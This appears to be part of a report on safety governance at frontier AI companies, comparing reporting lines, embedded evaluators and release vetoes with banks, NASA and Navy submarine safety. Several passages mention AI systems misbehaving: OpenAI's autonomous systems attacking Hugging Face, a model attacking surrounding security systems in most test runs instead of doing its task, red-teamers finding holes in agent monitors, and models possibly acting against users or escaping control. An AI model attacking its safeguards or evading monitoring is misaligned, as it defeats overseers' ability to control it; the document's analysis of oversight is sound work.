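They also tried comparing banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. In the 2019 paper they reported that this test also showed no effect of risk officers. But in a later summary, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) explained that too few banks were close enough to $50 billion to run this test for risk officers. The conclusion about the officers therefore rests mainly on the first comparison. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, the journal version, reaches the same conclusion.

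An earlier study by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), as summarised by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that American banks took on more risk after hiring a chief risk officer, judging by their use of derivatives between 1995 and 2010. They attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to be reckless afterwards. An AI company's executives could react the same way to hiring a head of safety, and take more risks with launches because they assume someone else is managing the danger.

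The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli scored how senior and well paid the risk officer was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues recorded only whether the bank had one. Ellul and Yerramilli also counted a chief credit officer with bank-wide duties as a risk officer, so every bank in their data had one by 2008, whereas Balasubramanyan and colleagues required the word "risk" in the title. A bank can meet even the stricter definition by appointing an officer to satisfy a regulator, and still leave the decisions to its traders.

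Dual reporting remains untested. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from banks' public filings whether a risk officer really reported to both superiors. If researchers can't see this at banks, which must by law disclose a great deal, they will find it even harder to see at AI companies.

A reporting line is also no use when nobody holds the post. Silicon Valley Bank went months without a chief risk officer before it failed in March 2023. *Rising to the Risks of a Changed Industry*, RMA's survey of bank risk officers, mentions an unnamed bank, evidently this one, that had no such officer "for an extended period of time". The vacancy probably didn't cause the failure by itself, because the bank still had a risk officer when it bought many of the long-term bonds that ruined it. But the post was empty for much of the time that rising interest rates were reducing the value of those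 bonds. An AI company could guard against this by naming a deputy in advance, with the same access to the board, and telling the directors at once when the post falls vacant.

### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI moved its safety teams further from the chief executive twice in 2026. An earlier change had partly prepared for this by making one person responsible for both capability and safety. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) announced that chief executive Sam Altman had given Mark Chen a larger role as chief research officer, with the task of pushing "the frontier in capability and safety".

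In late March 2026 Altman told staff that he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. The news site The Information reported that he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. Safety went to Chen, and security to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters*, a post on the satirical blog SiliconSnark (2026), mistakenly called Chen the company's "Chief Risk Officer". He is its chief research officer and, unlike a bank's chief risk officer, runs the work whose risks he is supposed to judge.

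In July Chen reorganised the teams again. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which drew on a Wired report, he told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became his interim replacement. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the aidatumpoint newsletter's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*.

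| Period in 2026 | Head of safety systems | Superiors below the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Until late March | Johannes Heidecke | None, as Altman oversaw safety directly |
| Late March to July | Johannes Heidecke | Mark Chen |
| From July | Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese, then Mark Chen |

Chen gave a practical reason for the July change. OpenAI was training models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly", which made it harder to coordinate safety work with everything else. He told Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a serious argument, because if a company sells a model within a few weeks of finishing it, a safety team that first sees the finished model can do little except object. A team involved from the start can ask for different training data or a narrower set of tools while those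 changes are still easy to make.

Brockman defended the wider reorganisation in similar terms in August, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as Calcalist reported.

Critics reply that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* presents both this argument and Chen's. Chen is responsible for producing new models, and he now also oversees the people who assess whether those models are dangerous. When Research and Safety disagree, he can settle the matter himself, and Altman may never learn of the disagreement. The nearest equivalent at a bank would be a risk officer who answered to the head of trading. The American rule for large banks doesn't allow that to be the officer's only reporting line.

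The comparison with trading is a little unfair to Chen, because much safety work is itself research. Finding out why a model deceives its users takes the same skills and computing power as improving it, and a research head is well placed to provide both. OpenAI's July change put this research and pre-release assessments under him, but the argument for having him supervise the research is much stronger.

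The new structure also lengthened the route for warnings. In August, disputing a report that it had disbanded its preparedness team, OpenAI told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical dangers and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain, whom it called "our head of safety". A warning from the biology lead would now pass through Jain, Glaese and Chen before it reached Altman, and Anthony Downs expected information to get lost in chains like this.

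Warnings can also reach the top through OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, its board committee for safety, or a message from a worried researcher to Altman. But informal routes depend on people who know each other, and OpenAI has been losing senior safety staff. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Heidecke, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, the former head of mission alignment Joshua Achiam, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. We can't conclude that the reporting changes drove them out, because many executives outside safety left in the same period, and one source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders.

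Judged by rank alone, safety might have gained in July, because a vice president now has the word in her title. TNW reads the title as a sign that OpenAI wants safety to stay a named priority. But the head of safety systems ended up one level lower than in June and two levels lower than in February. A company can announce a more senior title for safety and weaken its reporting line at the same time.

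It will be hard to tell from outside whether Chen or his critics are right. OpenAI should have fewer last-minute delays if safety staff influence models earlier, because its teams will have fixed problems in advance, but it would also have fewer if safety staff had stopped asking for them. A record of the changes safety staff requested during training, and how many of those the researchers made, would be better evidence. A rise in requests, with most of them accepted, would support Chen, while a fall in both requests and delays would support the critics, unless the models had also become easier to make safe.

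OpenAI could give its head of safety a second superior and still keep the early involvement that Chen wants. Jain could keep working under Glaese while a board committee set her pay, approved any decision to dismiss her and met her regularly without Glaese or Chen present. Altman is one of the company's eight directors, according to The Information's July 2026 leadership chart, so the committee would have to meet her without him too. Anthropic has a rule for reporting complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member, but an officer under pressure from colleagues also needs a route to the board.

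## Independence: distance from the builders and access to what they know

A private route to the board helps a head of safety only if she has something to report. Her team learns most of what it knows from the people who train the models, and those people may also influence the team's work, pay and career prospects.

Calling a safety team "independent" means little without saying from whom and in what respect. At least four things matter in an AI company: who tells the team's members what to test, who controls their pay, who decides what they can see, and who will offer them their next jobs. An evaluator at an outside charity may take no orders or money from a company but see only the files the company sends. An engineer who writes safety tests inside the training team can read every file, but the head of research sets her pay. A professor who reviews the company's work may be independent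 of it in the first three respects but hope to work there next year.

Embedded safety staff, who work beside the builders, hear about problems early and understand them. They are also easier to capture, meaning that they gradually come to judge things as the builders do. An evaluator who has spent six months helping a team repair a model will find it hard to tell the team that the model still isn't safe. Staff who sit elsewhere can say so more freely, but they may not learn about a problem until the model is on sale.

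Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argued for closeness to the builders in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Its main example was an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment, and a tester who has only the model can't see those procedures.

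### NASA before and after two accidents

NASA's safety staff were absent from a discussion of the risks before one fatal accident and too deferential before another. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Nobody thought to invite a safety officer to that discussion, according to the presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers.

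The commission's 1986 report on the Challenger accident has a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program". At the NASA centre that managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across NASA, but only two of his 20 staff worked on the shuttle's safety and reliability, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth. NASA responded by creating a headquarters safety office whose head reported to the agency's chief.

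Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, also killing seven people, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. This time safety staff did attend the meetings about the foam, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that they mostly accepted the analysis without challenging it. The shuttle programme funded the safety organisation that was supposed to check it. That organisation lacked the money and expertise to carry out detailed analyses of its own, which limited what its staff could contribute at the meetings.

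The board recommended creating an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. Headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also recommended that the headquarters safety office take direct control of all the shuttle's safety staff and have its own resources.

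NASA first adopted a version of the technical authority in which the chief engineer at headquarters delegated it to senior specialists in particular technical fields. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, preferred to work through the engineering managers at NASA's field centres, and by 2006 the agency had moved the authority to them. The programmes they check do not fund them, and they can take a disagreement with a programme manager up a separate chain as far as the administrator. The shuttle's safety staff stayed under the centre directors, although headquarters gained a say in choosing and appraising each centre's safety leader.

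This compromise kept the authority close to engineers who knew the hardware. It also left the authority with centres that want programmes to succeed, since programmes bring them work.

The new arrangement did make disagreement more visible. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA redesigned another part of the foam. Griffin overruled them, and they accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely. In 1986, by contrast, senior managers approved the Challenger launch without hearing about the previous night's argument.

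The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been (1 − 2/113)²², or about 68%.

More recent evidence is mixed. In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the space station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, and several thrusters failed on the way. After weeks of debate, NASA brought the capsule home empty. NASA's own investigation, published in February 2026, classed the flight as its most serious type of mishap and criticised leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware. NASA had technical authorities in place for both the launch and the return, so their existence can't explain why it was more cautious about the return.

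### Submarines

The Columbia board thought NASA could learn from the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. The Navy created it in December 1963, eight months after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. During Thresher's last stay in a shipyard, workers had tested 145 of these joints with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship. They found that 14% were below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 such joints would have been below standard.

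SUBSAFE covers only what keeps a submarine watertight and lets it recover from flooding. Within those limits, the Navy divides power among three groups. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule. Technical authorities set the standards and decide which engineering options are acceptable, and a programme manager can choose only among those. Compliance staff audit the shipyards and each submarine, checking for recorded measurements and test results showing that the work meets the standards. A programme manager who is running late can't relax a standard or certify his own work.

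All three groups belong to the same naval command, so the Navy achieved this separation without creating a new organisation. The technical authorities stay close enough to the work to understand it, but someone else is responsible for the delivery date.

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and did not have SUBSAFE certification. This comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because only three of the 16 sank after the Second World War. At that lower rate, the Navy would have lost about ten since 1963. Submarines have improved in other ways too, but this record is still much stronger evidence than NASA's 22 flights.

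The programme's auditors depend on records, and this weakness matters for AI. For about three decades, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. Outside inspectors missed the fraud for years, and it came to light in 2017 when a colleague in the laboratory noticed altered test cards.

### Effective challenge

The safety staff in the Columbia meetings failed to provide what banks call "effective challenge". In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another American regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, called for it in guidance on the mathematical models that banks use to price loans and estimate losses. They defined it as critical analysis by objective and informed people who can get a model changed.

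The guidance listed three things that challengers need. The first is an incentive to find fault, which is stronger when they are separate from the developers and their pay doesn't depend on approving the model. The second is the competence to understand the model. The third is influence, which comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

Separating safety reviewers from builders tends to improve the reviewers' incentives but reduce their competence. A bank can lessen this problem by hiring good modellers into a separate validation team, because the mathematics of a loan model is much the same in both teams. This is harder in an AI company because much of the relevant knowledge concerns one training run and may exist only in researchers' notes and conversations.

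In April 2026, regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter version that does not cover generative AI. The three conditions are still a good test for a safety team, but banks have to work out for themselves how to apply them to language models.

### Internal audit in an AI company

Schuett proposes internal audit partly because part-time directors depend on executives for their information. When a chief risk officer tells the board how dangerous a model is, a chief auditor can tell it how far to trust that assessment. The auditor might report that the company never tested for a certain capability, or that the people who interpreted the results had also built the model.

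Schuett's auditors would work outside the teams that build the AI. To check whether a company follows its frontier safety framework, they would learn what those teams know by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents. They could also receive reports from employees who are afraid to approach their managers.

Schuett acknowledges that audits annoy people and take time. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and auditors might have added weeks or months if they had found faults in the methods. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, so Schuett wants outside checks as well. The benefits also depend on having good auditors, and few people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

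*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) turns the proposal into design choices, starting with what to audit.

| What auditors check | Examples | How fast the findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, filters on harmful output | Fast | High |
| The systems around it | Access to model weights, logging, monitoring | At a medium pace | Medium |
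| Governance | Release rules, safety committees, board oversight | Slowly | Low |

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. A company that audited its models once a year would release about three between audits. Governance changes more slowly, so auditing it annually makes more sense. But a company with excellent committees could still miss a dangerous capability because its tests were poor, and an auditor who looked only at governance would probably miss it too.

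Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed staffing model, in which a chief auditor employed by the company brings in outside specialists. The specialists would supply expertise the company's own auditors lack and some distance from the builders, and the chief auditor could give each of them access only to the secrets they need. A fully internal team is less likely to leak secrets but raises more doubts about its independence. They found little evidence that anyone was yet checking AI companies' governance in this way.

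### METR at Anthropic

AI companies have moved faster on outside evaluators than on internal auditors. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

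Publication rights were harder to settle than office space. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. In the end, Anthropic got no veto over METR's conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported, but it can require redactions.

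In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

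Earlier redactions had been much lighter. In a March 2026 review of a different Anthropic report, METR (2026) counted five and judged that publishing the missing passages would have added little to public understanding. Better access may expose evaluators to more secrets, in which case readers will have to take more on trust.

Even so, the public learned something through this access that it would not otherwise have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator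 implied a factor of 1.97.

METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic, on substance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside reviewers can also have influence. In May, METR (2026) updated its review of an earlier risk report. The update anticipated changes to the report, which METR said it expected Anthropic to publish.

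The blogger SE Gyges doubts that any of this is a real check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September, before the terms were public, that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to decline the audit.

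METR looks more financially independent. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it should be able to survive a quarrel with one company. It isn't wholly independent of the industry, and acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to models and tokens (the units in which they meter use). It depends most on companies for information, because without Anthropic's cooperation it would lose most of what makes its reports valuable.

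Accenture, Anthropic's other large partner, is harder to call independent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it may have more to lose than METR from a damning report on a leading developer. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

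### Four evaluators at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's terms appear in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

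| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
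| What evaluators can disclose about the limits | Whether findings depended on redacted material | How redactions affected the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and the effect |

The main difference is access to people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would probably make an engineer hesitate to tell Apollo privately that a test had gone wrong.

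Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects the company against gossip, and a careful evaluator would want to check such claims anyway. But it works badly for events that left no record, which are the ones an embedded evaluator is best placed to hear about.

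By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* had reported that limits on Apollo's access might leave it unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees.

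Narrow access can still be enough to answer a narrow question. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which one or two people spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. A tester can demonstrate a weakness in a monitoring system, but checking the claim that no model has tried to undermine its safeguards requires searching almost everything the models have done.

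Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a different role. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, but it is closer to embedded safety work than to assurance.

OpenAI can redact Transluce's public report, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version, and Transluce can take complaints directly to that committee. This arrangement is worth copying because it gives directors information that doesn't pass through the executives, much as Schuett wants internal audit to do. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI approves which of its staff take part.

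### Insiders and outsiders together

One way out of the dilemma is to embed safety staff with the builders and have a separate body check them. Whether this works depends mostly on what information that body can access.

Suppose embedded staff notice 80% of serious problems but, out of loyalty or fear, tell the board about only half of those, so the board hears about 40%. Suppose outside evaluators find only 40% of the problems but report 90% of what they find, so the board would hear about 36% from them alone. These numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison of three arrangements.

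| What the outsiders can see | Share of problems the board hears about |
|---|---|
| Only what embedded staff choose to report | 40% |
| What they find through their own separate tests | 62% |
| Everything that embedded staff have noticed | 76% |

In the first arrangement, the outsiders add nothing because they learn only what the board already knows. In the second, each group catches some of what the other misses, and the board hears nothing in 38% of cases (0.6 × 0.64). In the third, the outsiders report nine tenths of the problems that embedded staff noticed and kept quiet about. They do better than in the second arrangement even if they discover nothing themselves.

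Embedded staff and outside evaluators are most useful together when the outsiders can read the insiders' raw test results, notes and messages, and talk to them without needing permission. METR seems to have clearly better access at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI, although Anthropic's redactions limit how much the public benefits. OpenAI probably needs outside evaluators more than Anthropic does, because it has put its safety teams under its head of research.

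The Navy's auditors also had the advantage of knowing what a sound pipe joint looked like. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI model might try to escape human control, so talk of "auditing" is premature. She would rather see the evidence published so that many researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Heavy redaction is therefore worrying even when the evaluators are honest, because six people with full access can still misread ambiguous evidence. METR says much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

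Adding checkers also makes it easier for each to assume that another has looked. Schuett warns that a board may believe its company's safety framework is working when the company never put parts of it into practice. OpenAI has four outside organisations working on four different tasks, so someone needs to keep a list of what none of them has examined. A chief auditor who answers to the board would be a natural choice.

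Embedded staff also need some protection. A company could rotate them between product teams every year or so, before they become too loyal to one team, and have someone outside those teams set their pay. Each move would sacrifice some expertise. The simplest improvement for the outsiders would be a fixed term of access, perhaps two years, that the company could not cut short after an unwelcome report.

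## Veto: who can stop a model's release

Outside evaluators can show that a model is dangerous, but only someone inside the company can keep it off the market. Developers describe this power with words like "oversight", "review" and "sign-off", which can mean anything from giving advice to cancelling a launch. Readers can tell these powers apart by asking who has to act before a release and what happens if the safety staff don't respond.

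### Five powers

The table runs from the weakest power to the strongest.

| Power | What the head of safety can do | If she says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend against the release | The release goes ahead |
| Right to escalate | Take her objection to someone more senior, such as the board | The release goes ahead |
| Veto with an override | Stop the release unless a named superior overrules her | The release goes ahead |
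| Veto | Stop the release, with no appeal | The release goes ahead |
| Required signature | Stop the release by not signing | The release waits |

A required signature is usually stronger than a veto because any delay in the safety decision also delays the release. If the head of safety is ill in launch week, a model she could have vetoed goes on sale anyway, but a model that needs her signature can't be released until she or her deputy has read the results and signed.

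The detailed terms of each power can change this order. A required signature gives the signer little control if she may only confirm that the tests took place, and a company can let someone overrule a refusal to sign as easily as it can a veto. A right to escalate is much stronger if the launch has to wait for a reply. Otherwise, a head of safety who writes to the board the day before a launch will probably get her answer after customers have the model.

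A chief executive who can overrule the head of safety in a corridor conversation will probably do so more often than one who must send the board written reasons the same day.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster", so it can't hold up a release by failing to reach a view. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes nearly the opposite rule for training. The company's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The people who want to continue therefore have to show that it is safe.

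### Two reviewers

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the effect of an extra approval by comparing organisations where any one reviewer can accept a project with those where every reviewer must approve it.

Suppose an AI company has two reviewers, one from Research and one from Safety, who judge models independently. Each approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. If either can approve a release alone, an unsafe model is blocked only when both reject it, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so 36% of unsafe models are released. If both must approve, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% are released. Requiring both approvals also reduces the share of safe models released from 99% to 81%.

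| Rule | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| Either may approve | 36% | 99% |
| Both must approve, judging independently | 4% | 81% |
| Both must approve, but one copies the other | 20% | 90% |

Few companies would choose to let either reviewer approve a release alone. But they can create this arrangement by accident if a product team can ask a second executive after the first refuses.

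Giving Safety a veto also means holding back more safe models. Suppose 10 of every 100 finished models are unsafe. If only Research reviews them, the company releases 2 unsafe models and holds back 9 safe ones. If Safety also has a veto, the company releases 0.4 unsafe models on average and holds back about 17 safe ones. The veto prevents 1.6 unsafe releases and blocks another 8.1 safe ones, so it is worth having if an unsafe release does more than about five times as much harm as holding back a safe model. If only 1 model in 100 is unsafe, the harm has to be about 56 times as large. The harm from a pathogen could easily be that large, unlike the harm from a chatbot that is occasionally rude.

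The last row of the table describes a safety reviewer with no evidence of her own. She sees only the results that Research chose to show her and finds them as convincing as Research did, so she approves whatever Research approves and her veto adds nothing. If she copies Research half the time and judges independently the other half, 12% of unsafe models and 85.5% of safe ones pass.

If a chief executive overrides half of her vetoes at random, the figures are the same, because half of the models she stopped go on sale anyway. An override does less damage if the chief executive knows something she didn't, and it may correct her mistakes.

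### OpenAI's three bodies

OpenAI's rules give roles to its Safety Advisory Group, leadership and board. For each release that the *Preparedness Framework* covers, the advisory group reads a report on what the model can do and, if the model needs safeguards, a second report on how well they work. The group can then recommend the release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest alternatives. It must try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

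The group does make the final decision on a few questions, including whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This matters because the framework doesn't require a review of models it doesn't cover.

The chief executive or a person he designates makes the release decision and accepts any remaining risk. The framework does not bar him from designating the head of research.

The Safety and Security Committee sits above them and is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Under the framework, the board can reverse a decision, and the committee can review decisions and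 demand information.

*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the committee can halt a release it finds unsafe, but Kolter told O'Brien that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than an order, although the chief executive would find it hard to refuse one from the board that controls his company. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

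The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure to raise capital more easily. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the change on conditions, including that OpenAI's decisions about safety and security put those concerns ahead of financial ones. The agreement with California also lets Kolter, who sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, attend all of the company board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers that the committee already had.

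In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He also attends the company board's meetings but has no vote there. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests.

On paper, only the chief executive or his delegate has to act for OpenAI to release a model. If the advisory group and the committee both say nothing, the launch goes ahead. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a firmer rule that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But someone has to judge what is acceptable, and for that the document refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework*.

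The committee may also be close to the last row of the table, because company leaders brief it on the safety tests. If it hears only their account, it will usually agree with them. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy group and one of OpenAI's sharper critics, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee "is actually able to hire staff". Staff could read the test results directly. The committee is also due to receive complete reports from Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, which should help in the same way.

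### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve a model's release, so the officer can hold up a launch by withholding approval. The company's rules also require approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in only one defined case.

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to elect a majority of the board. The Trust therefore has only indirect influence over an ordinary release. It could elect directors who would replace an incautious chief executive, but that takes months, and a launch may be a week away.

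How much the officer's approval adds depends on who holds the post. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. A cofounder understands the models and is harder to intimidate than a junior executive. But Kaplan also has a large stake in the company's success and gets much of his information from the same researchers as the chief executive, so the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

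Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows the company to release a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the body makes no decision, the company can't release the model. But "appropriate corporate governance body" could describe a council of safety specialists or a committee of product executives, and these would probably reach different decisions about a borderline model.

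Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, specifies what happens to a risky model more clearly than it specifies who decides. Meta would not release a model it classed as high risk, and would stop developing one it classed as critical. Senior decision-makers review the classification. In practice this gives them the veto, because the category they choose largely determines what Meta does with the model.

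The risk governance ratings that Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025 are a poor guide to who can stop a launch. OpenAI scored far higher than Anthropic for its advisory and board committees, but OpenAI can release a model without either committee's approval, whereas Anthropic needs an officer's approval. The ratings reflect which bodies a company has described in writing, including those that can only advise.

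### The Astra pause and release

OpenAI's Astra model is the best recent test of these rules because the company delayed it, released it and then cancelled its successor within two months.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities and paused some work on it |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
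| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra as GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | News broke that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Astra was the first model OpenAI put at this level. A separate incident, in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, caused the two-week training pause. Astra was not involved in the attack.

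The August pause was narrower than the framework seems to require. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced stricter security controls and paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet them.

The partial pause can reasonably be defended, because OpenAI had concluded only that it couldn't rule out Astra being Critical, and it announced new controls the same day. However, its own governance framework describes treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule that out. OpenAI had also expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it still described a revision as future work. In its announcements, OpenAI doesn't name the person who decided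 that a partial pause was enough.

The evidence for releasing Astra was fairly strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another OpenAI test, based on the Hugging Face incident, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the runs that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did.

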